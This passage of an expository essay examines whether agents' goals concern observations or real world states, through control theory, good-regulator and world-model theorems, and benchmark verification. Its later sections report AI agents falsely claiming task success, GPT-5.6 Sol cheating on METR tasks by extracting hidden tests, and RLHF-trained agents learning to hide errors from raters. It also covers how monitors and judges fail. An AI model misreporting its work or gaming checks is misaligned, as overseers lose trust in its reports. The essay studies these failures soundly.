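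A person who notices the candle may move it away, even though this lowers the reading. Powers can explain this with his hierarchy of control, in which higher levels control more abstract perceptions and set the reference values for lower ones. She is then controlling a perception that the room is warm, based on the candle, the reading and the chill in the air. But "perception" now includes what she infers about the room, so the theory no longer shows that she wants a certain input. To find out whether she wants a warm room or only the perception of one, we would have to offer her the perception without the warmth, as the experience machine does.

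### Preferences over observations or hidden states

The same choice arises in *active inference*, a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises the theory as modelling organisms that minimise *variational free energy* under a model of how their observations arise. Roughly, this quantity is low when the model makes the observations likely and the organism's beliefs about hidden states fit those observations, so the agents in this theory do have beliefs.

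To plan, such an agent chooses the action with the lowest *expected free energy*. The theorist represents the agent's goals as a distribution P that gives a high probability to whatever the agent prefers. P can be a distribution over observations *o* or over hidden states *w*, which gives two versions:

- F_obs(*a*) = KL[Q(*o* | *a*) ‖ P(*o*)] + A(*a*)
- F_state(*a*) = KL[Q(*w* | *a*) ‖ P(*w*)] + A(*a*)

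Q is what the agent predicts will happen after action *a*, and KL measures how far that prediction is from what the agent prefers. The last term, A, is the average uncertainty about the observation when the state is known.

Suppose the valve robot again chooses between turning the wheel, which gives a 0.82 chance of a closed valve, and taping the sensor, which gives a 0.10 chance. This time it takes only one reading from its 90% accurate sensor. P assigns a probability of 0.95 to "closed", which refers to the sensor reading in the first version and the valve position in the second. The table shows the expected free energy in bits.

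| Preferences over | Turning the wheel | Taping the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Hidden states | 0.63 | 3.43 |

The robot tapes the sensor if its preferences are over observations and turns the wheel if they are over hidden states. The theory doesn't determine which version describes an organism, so it can't be used to show that all goals are about observations.

Even with preferences over hidden states, the robot has some reason to use the tape, because a taped sensor's reading is perfectly predictable, which reduces A from 0.47 to 0. If P gave a closed valve a probability of only 0.55, taping the sensor would score 0.65 and turning the wheel 0.70. The robot prefers the lower score, so it would use the tape.

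### Whether a good regulator must contain a model

A defender of the argument could say that simple devices like thermostats don't matter because anything that controls its environment well must contain a model of that environment. The best-known argument for this requirement is in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970).

Conant and Ashby consider a system that produces events *S*, such as changes in the weather, and a regulator that responds with events *R*. Together these determine an outcome *Z*, such as the room's temperature. They define successful regulation as minimizing the entropy of *Z*, which means making the outcome as predictable as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same event, so that *R* is a function of *S*.

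The proof starts from the assumption that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the more likely outcome would make *Z* more predictable, so the regulator could not have been optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to a given event must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and we can keep one of them and drop the others without making *Z* less predictable.

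The main difficulty is calling this function a "model". Suppose that closing a pair of thick shutters keeps the room at 12 °C whatever the weather. A regulator that always closes them is optimal, because it makes the temperature perfectly predictable. Its response is technically a function of the weather, but a constant one, so it contains no information about the weather. Under this definition of success, a steady 12 °C is also as good as a steady 20 °C.

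Conant and Ashby acknowledge that an unnecessarily complicated regulator can be optimal without being a model in their sense. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth calls their paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He writes that the paper's claim is false if making a model means working out a system's variables and structure from information about them.

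Conant and Ashby also consider a regulator that responds to errors after they occur, as a thermostat does, to be inferior to one that responds to the causes of errors. A cow has both kinds of control. A centre in its brain makes its body generate heat when its blood cools, but its skin normally detects cold air first, so it begins to warm itself before its blood temperature falls.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result with a different idea of a model. It starts with a set of good situations, such as all those in which the room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. An agent is a good regulator if this set contains a group of situations that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can then interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its sensors.

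For example, the group of situations for a thermostat excludes those that lead to a cold room, such as ones with a long-burning candle. An observer can treat each state of the thermostat as the belief that the room is in one of the conditions that occur with that state within the group. This resembles Rosenschein and Kaelbling's definition, and these beliefs are also true as long as the thermostat stays within the group.

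Virgo and colleagues stress that the beliefs depend on the observer as much as on the agent. Another observer might choose a different set of good situations and ascribe different beliefs. The model may also be trivial, with the same belief for every state of the agent. Their theorem therefore supports the claim that every successful regulator can be *described* as having beliefs, but that description doesn't require the regulator to represent anything in particular.

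### What robust agents must have learned

More recent theorems concern agents that can do many things. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision and keeps performing well when its environment changes. They assume that the decision doesn't affect the environment and that the best decision depends on what the environment is like. The agent also knows which change has occurred but can't retrain afterwards.

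"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proves that, for almost all the decision tasks it considers, knowing the agent's best decision under every change of a certain kind is enough to reconstruct the causal model of all the variables that affect its success. The exceptions are finely balanced cases in which some variable makes no difference to the average result. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss very weak causal links.

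For example, a robot without a sensor has to report whether a valve is open or closed, and scores 1 if it is right. We tell it that somebody has shut the valve with probability *q*, and otherwise left it as it was. If the valve is normally closed with probability *p*, it is now closed with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*, so the robot should report "closed" once this exceeds 0.5. If it switches from "open" to "closed" at *q* = 0.375, its decisions imply that *p* = 0.2, even if no variable in its program stores this probability.

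The conditions are demanding because the agent has to cope with changes to every relevant variable, including ones it can't observe. A thermostat that works in one kind of house and fails near candles doesn't meet them. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to reveal only part of the causal model. They also expect the result to extend to agents whose decisions affect the environment, but they don't prove this.

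### What general agents must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can achieve many different goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities of moving between them, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the state perfectly and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. For every goal with up to *n* steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance.

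The proof gives the agent either-or goals. For example, we could ask the valve robot to choose between two tasks that both require 100 attempts to close a stiff valve. The robot succeeds at the first if at most *k* attempts work, and at the second if more than *k* do. If each attempt works with probability 0.8, a good agent will choose the second task when *k* is small and switch to the first when *k* is around 80. From the switching point, we can estimate the probability of success per attempt implied by the robot's policy.

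If *P* is the true probability of a change of state, the error in the probability recovered from the agent's choices is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

With *P* = 0.8, *δ* = 0.1 and *n* = 101, the error is at most 0.06. But the recovered model may miss rare events. With *P* = 0.001, the error can be as large as 0.0047, which is more than the probability itself, so the model might give the event a probability of zero. An agent can therefore be generally competent, by this definition, without having learned about a rare sensor fault.

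Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent with only immediate goals needn't have learned any of these probabilities. If it only has to reach a certain state on the next step, it can choose the right action without knowing how likely that action is to work. This limits their conclusion against Brooks, that no one can build a general agent that doesn't learn a world model. That conclusion applies to agents that can pursue long sequences of goals, and Brooks's office robots had only a few fixed layers.

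In tests on simulated agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered a more accurate model as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The simulations were small, but they suggest that good average performance may be enough for the method to work.

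In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves results that assume only good average performance and also cover agents that can't observe everything. His result about memory comes closest to showing that an agent needs something like a belief. Suppose a robot either closes or opens a valve, leaves the room, and sees the same dark corridor in both cases. It must then bet on whether the valve is closed. The probability that it is closed is 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, but a robot that can't remember which case it is in has to bet the same way in both. On average it loses 44% of the success it could have had, so a robot that does much better must have a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

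This result depends on which bets the robot has to make. If the valve were almost always closed, a robot could do well by always betting on "closed", without remembering anything. Nayebi accepts that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

### "Any agent" or only general ones

These results support a claim only about agents with broad abilities. A thermostat has one task and needs no predictions, so the theorems about general agents don't apply to it. Conant and Ashby's theorem and the one by Virgo and colleagues cover simple regulators, but under their definitions, even a constant response or a trivial interpretation counts as a model.

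Richens and colleagues also caution that they have shown only that the agent's choices encode a world model. They haven't shown that the agent uses it to plan, or what the agent knows. This world model consists of probabilities for what will happen after each action, which an agent needs to choose a plan. Testing whether a goal has been achieved requires information about the present state, which their agents observe perfectly.

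*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and might not observe the state at all. The agent in the proof makes one informed choice at the start, between two incompatible goals, and then moves at random until it has succeeded or failed. It has no time limit, and Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if delay were penalized. The first choice depends on how the world works, so it reveals a world model, even though the agent may never find out whether it has succeeded.

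In Cifuentes's framework, goals concern the real states of the world. He points out that if they concerned observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For example, if every state produced the same observation, the agent's actions would make no difference to whether it met its goal. His proof that agents must have learned about the world therefore depends on their goals being about the world, but it doesn't require an agent ever to judge whether it has met those goals.

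## Checks made outside the agent

An agent doesn't have to judge its own success if something else can. When the robot reports that the valve is closed, the operator can ignore the report and send an inspector to look. Researchers use outside checks to test agents built on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. These agents receive a task in ordinary language, carry it out by calling software tools, and usually finish by describing what they did.

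### Reading the final state

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a set of test tasks in which an agent handles customer service for a simulated shop or airline. The agent can read or change the shop's database only through tools, such as one that records a return. A second language model plays the customer.

In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so the agent should record the return and change nothing else. When the conversation ends, a test program calculates the score

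*r* = *r*_action × *r*_output.

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the correct actions would have produced. The second is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain both "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that announces a return without recording it scores 0, even if its messages contain both numbers.

This comparison works only if exactly one final database is correct. Yao and colleagues therefore worded each customer's instructions to allow only one outcome. They ran every shop task more than 40 times and checked those with low success rates for ambiguities.

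*OSWorld* (2024) applies the same idea to ordinary computer use. Each of its 369 tasks starts from a saved copy of a virtual computer and has its own script for inspecting the computer afterwards. The agent works mainly from screenshots, while the script has what *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) calls privileged access to files and the internal state of applications. If an agent types a new setting into a window but doesn't save it, the screen may show the new value while the file still contains the old one. The script would catch this mistake because it has better information than the agent. *GameWorld* (2026) similarly reads the internal variables of computer games, because working out the result from the pixels or asking another model can introduce errors.

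An agent can reach the correct final state without doing the task properly. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could record Mei Davis's return without asking her to confirm it, which would break the shop's rules but still earn a score of 1. If the test program checked only whether water was flowing, it would also pass a robot that stopped the water by crushing the pipe.

### Reports that the state contradicts

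An outside check also lets researchers count how often agents are wrong about their own success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 published runs by eight language models on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. Advani sorted the final messages of these failed runs with a list of phrases, counting "successfully" or "all set" as a claim of success and "unable" or "I cannot" as an admission of failure. The agent claimed success in 616 of the failed runs and admitted failure in 753, and the other 361 were ambiguous. Labels assigned by hand to 200 of the runs agreed with the phrase list 91.5% of the time.

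A second set of tasks, AppWorld, involves apps for email, shopping and music. Its agents write "success" or "fail" in a database field, so nobody has to interpret a message. Advani left out two agent designs that always write "success", as well as runs in which the agent wrote nothing.

| Tasks | Failed runs | Share with a false report of success |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 393 | 45% |
| τ²-bench, shop | 895 | 47% |
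| τ²-bench, telephone company | 442 | 3% |
| τ²-bench, all | 1,730 | 36% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% |

These are percentages of failures; false reports make up about 6% of all τ²-bench runs. The AppWorld agents also used older models, such as GPT-4-Turbo, so results from the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable. Among the τ²-bench models, the share of failures with a false report ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Advani found that this reasoning tended to explain why the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

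In the telephone company tasks, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, which may be why false reports were rare there. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because τ²-bench has just one set of tasks like this and it produced only 15 false reports.

An agent can falsely report success without believing it succeeded. A BDI program's verdict follows from its stored beliefs, but a language model may write "all set" for other reasons. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested six models on tasks in which a tool had visibly failed. Under the standard instructions, they reported success in 22.8% of responses. For the first three models, the figure was 85.0% in "forced-choice" scenarios and close to zero in neutral ones. The scenarios differed in content as well as wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt, but missing observations don't explain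 the false reports.

*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found a similar ambiguity in agents that move around simulated environments and have to report when they finish. Some reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation or used the report simply to end the task, and their behaviour doesn't show which. The opposite error was also common. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the required state in 399 runs but failed to report it in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around. Checking the state directly can detect both errors without determining what the agent believed.

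### Passing a check without doing the task

An agent may also satisfy the test program without doing what the task asks. In June 2026, this made it hard for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to estimate the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

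| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. All three come from the same model and the same set of tasks, so the gap between the first and last rows reflects different definitions of success. Extracting the answer achieves the goal of passing the tests but not the goal of writing the software. The checker's verdict corresponds to the sensor reading in an observation-directed goal, and exploiting the checker resembles the reward tampering that Everitt and colleagues analysed. The results don't show what goal GPT-5.6 Sol was pursuing, though, and METR notes that the wording of the instructions can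 affect how often a model cheats.

Even the lowest estimate depends on a further check, because METR had to recognise cheating before counting it as failure. Any exploit it missed would have raised the figure.

### The checker also has to observe

The defender can still correctly reply that an outside checker also judges by its own observations and beliefs, as does anyone who checks the checker.

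τ-bench may seem to avoid this regress, since its test program reads the database directly. It can do so because the simulated shop contains no parcels or bank accounts, only records of them, so the database is the relevant world state. In a real shop, the same record would be evidence that a refund was on its way, and it could be wrong. The correct final state also comes from human judgment. A person had to decide what Mei Davis's instructions required, and a mistake there would make the program reject good work or accept bad work.

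The weak conclusion therefore holds for checkers as well as agents, but a checker is still useful if it can observe something the agent can't. A checker can also observe less than the agent, which causes problems when designers train the agent on the checker's verdicts.

### Training an agent on what a rater can see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of a model's attempts and choose the better one. A program learns to score attempts in a way that predicts these choices, and training then makes the model favour behaviour that the program scores highly. The paper examines what happens when the people see only part of what the model did.

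Let *G*(*s*) be the true value of a run *s*, meaning the whole sequence of world states that it passes through. The rater sees only the observations *o* that the run produces, and she has a belief B about which run took place. To her, the run is worth

*G*_obs(*s*) = Σ B(*s*′ | *o*) *G*(*s*′),

where the sum is over all possible runs *s*′. Training on her choices makes the agent maximise the average of *G*_obs instead of the average of *G*. She overestimates a run by *E*⁺ = max(0, *G*_obs − *G*) and underestimates it by *E*⁻ = max(0, *G* − *G*_obs). Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained agent with one that behaves in the truly best way:

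- **Deceptive inflation:** The trained agent looks better to the rater than the best agent would, and she overestimates it more on average.
- **Overjustification:** The trained agent is actually worse than the best agent, but the rater underestimates it less on average.

In their example of deceptive inflation, an agent has to install CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log of the agent's work. The agent can suppress error messages, so a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it.

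To see how this affects training, suppose that a successful installation is worth 10, no attempt is worth 0 and a visible failure is worth −5. A hidden failure is worth −6, because nobody knows to repair it. The installation works half the time, and a rater who finds no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
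|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA and shows any errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any errors | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Doesn't try to install CUDA | 0 | −0.6 |

The agent learns to hide errors, although showing them is better for the user. A more suspicious rater would prevent this. If she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above five in six, she rates an empty log below an error message, so the agent does better by showing its errors.

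A rater's suspicion can also cause overjustification. In another example, the agent has to install NumPy, a Python package, and the log normally contains no message when the installation succeeds. If the rater tends to assume the agent skipped the step, the agent learns to print a long, detailed log that she would prefer not to read. She then knows the installation worked, but the agent has made the result worse to convince her.

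Lang and colleagues prove that if each world state always produces the same observation, and training on the rater's choices leads the agent away from the best behaviour, then at least one of the two failures must occur. For every run, *G*_obs − *G* = *E*⁺ − *E*⁻. The trained agent looks better than the best agent but is worse, so its average of *G*_obs − *G* must be higher. That requires a higher average *E*⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower average *E*⁻, which is overjustification.

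If the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, the gap between appearance and reality would disappear. She would expect the right average value even without looking, just as a robot that updates soundly gains no confidence from readings it has faked. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. They also gave the training program a correct model of the rater's beliefs. In three of four small test cases, the agent then learned the best behaviour where ordinary training had failed, though they attribute one of the three successes to luck. The method can't always work, because the rater's choices sometimes don't contain enough information to determine what she values.

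### How much a second verdict adds

The value of an outside check depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose that 5% of an agent's runs end in a false report of success, and that the checker wrongly passes 10% of false reports. The chance that a false report gets through is

P(false report) × P(checker passes it | false report).

If the checker's errors are independent of the agent's, false reports get through 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% of the time, a tenfold improvement. But if both read the same faulty sensor, the checker passes every false report and the rate stays at 5%. A second operator at Three Mile Island would not have caught the error by looking at the same light on the control panel.

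Most real cases probably lie between these. The table is based on the assumption that some share of false reports comes from a fault that also misleads every checker, and that the checkers err independently on the rest.

| Share of false reports from a common fault | Get past one checker | Get past two checkers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| One in five | 1.4% | 1.04% |
| Half | 2.75% | 2.53% |
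| All | 5% | 5% |

If one in five false reports comes from a fault the checkers share, adding more of them cannot bring the rate below 1%. Evidence from a different source would help more than another checker of the same kind.

A checker can share an agent's mistakes without sharing its physical sensors. Many developers ask a second language model to read a record of an agent's work and judge whether it succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges of τ²-bench runs. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more doubtful than a real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best judge scored 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't raise the best score, so missing information about the task wasn't the main problem. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence of success, and false reports contain such messages.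 All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may do better.

Advani also trained simple statistical classifiers on the same kind of text, which scored about 0.83 on tasks they hadn't seen. When each method could send 10% of runs for human review, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%, barely more than the 10% a random selection would catch. At those rates, the share of runs with undetected false reports would fall from 5% to 1.4% with the classifier and to about 4.4% with the judge.

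The classifier read the same kind of record as the judges, but it had learned which wording tends to accompany a failure from examples labelled with the help of the database. That connection to the state is indirect and doesn't transfer well, and the score fell to about 0.69 when Advani trained a classifier on airline tasks and tested it on the shop, or the reverse. Half of the runs it flagged for review were false alarms. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style also changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in roughly 20–25% of cases. For important tasks, Advani recommends checking directly whether the agent's account matches the state of the environment.

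### Proofs about what an agent will believe

Engineers can also check an agent's program before they let it act. In *model checking*, a tool goes through every possible execution of a program and tests whether a logical formula holds in all of them. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, use this method on BDI agents. Ideally, they would prove

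□¬*bad*,

which means that nothing bad ever happens. That would require an accurate model of the physical world, so they prove

□B¬*bad*

instead, where B means that the agent believes what follows. The agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. They state that their guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects".

In one example from Dennis and colleagues, a robot searches for a person buried in a collapsed building, which is represented by a grid of nine squares. The robot may leave once it believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty. Whenever the program requests sensor input, the model checker tries both possibilities, that the robot detects a person and that it doesn't. They used this method to prove that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe that it has visited every square.

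To prove that the robot will *actually* find the person, they had to add three assumptions:

- The robot believes it sees a person exactly when the two are in the same square.
- The robot believes it has reached a square exactly when it is there.
- The person doesn't move.

The first two assumptions have the same form as the one Winikoff and colleagues needed, that an agent's beliefs match the world on the conditions it tests. Here each concerns one part of the robot, its sensors or its motors, which engineers can test separately. Without the third assumption, the proof fails because the person could keep moving out of the squares the robot is about to search.

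A second robot has to lift rubble off the person until its sensors report that the area is clear. Dennis and colleagues proved that once the robot believed it knew where the person was, it would eventually either intend to free them or believe they were already free. They couldn't prove that it would ever believe the person was free, because its sensors might never report that the area was clear.

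Engineers still use this approach. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives this example of a property to prove: an agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. The equivalent proof for the valve robot would show that it will eventually believe the valve is closed, and a robot with its sensor jammed at "closed" satisfies that property immediately. The proof can still rule out mistakes in the program, such as stopping while the robot believes the valve is open, but someone else has to check the sensor.

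### Monitoring the assumptions

Trying every combination of inputs soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a cruise control program with four true-or-false inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. These have 16 combinations. If engineers assume that a driver never presses both pedals at once, they can leave out four of them. But the program might crash in one of those four, and a proof that left it out would not cover a real driver who pressed both pedals.

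Ferrando and colleagues therefore use one description of the assumption to generate both the inputs for the model checker and a *runtime monitor*. The monitor is a program that watches the agent while it runs and signals an error when the agent's inputs violate the assumption. If this happens during testing, the engineers can correct the assumption and repeat the proof. If it happens in use, the system can hand control to a person or switch to a safe backup. In a later paper, *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (2021), Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues add a simpler language for writing assumptions and apply the method to cruise control and a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity.

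The monitor watches the agent's actions and the messages that add or remove the agent's beliefs, not the road itself, so it can detect a false assumption only if the fault produces a forbidden pattern in those messages. For the valve robot, engineers could assume that the sensor never reads "closed" while a flow meter registers running water. If the sensor jams on "closed" while the valve is open, a working flow meter's reading will conflict with the sensor's, and the monitor will signal an error. Without the flow meter, no rule about the messages could reveal the jam.
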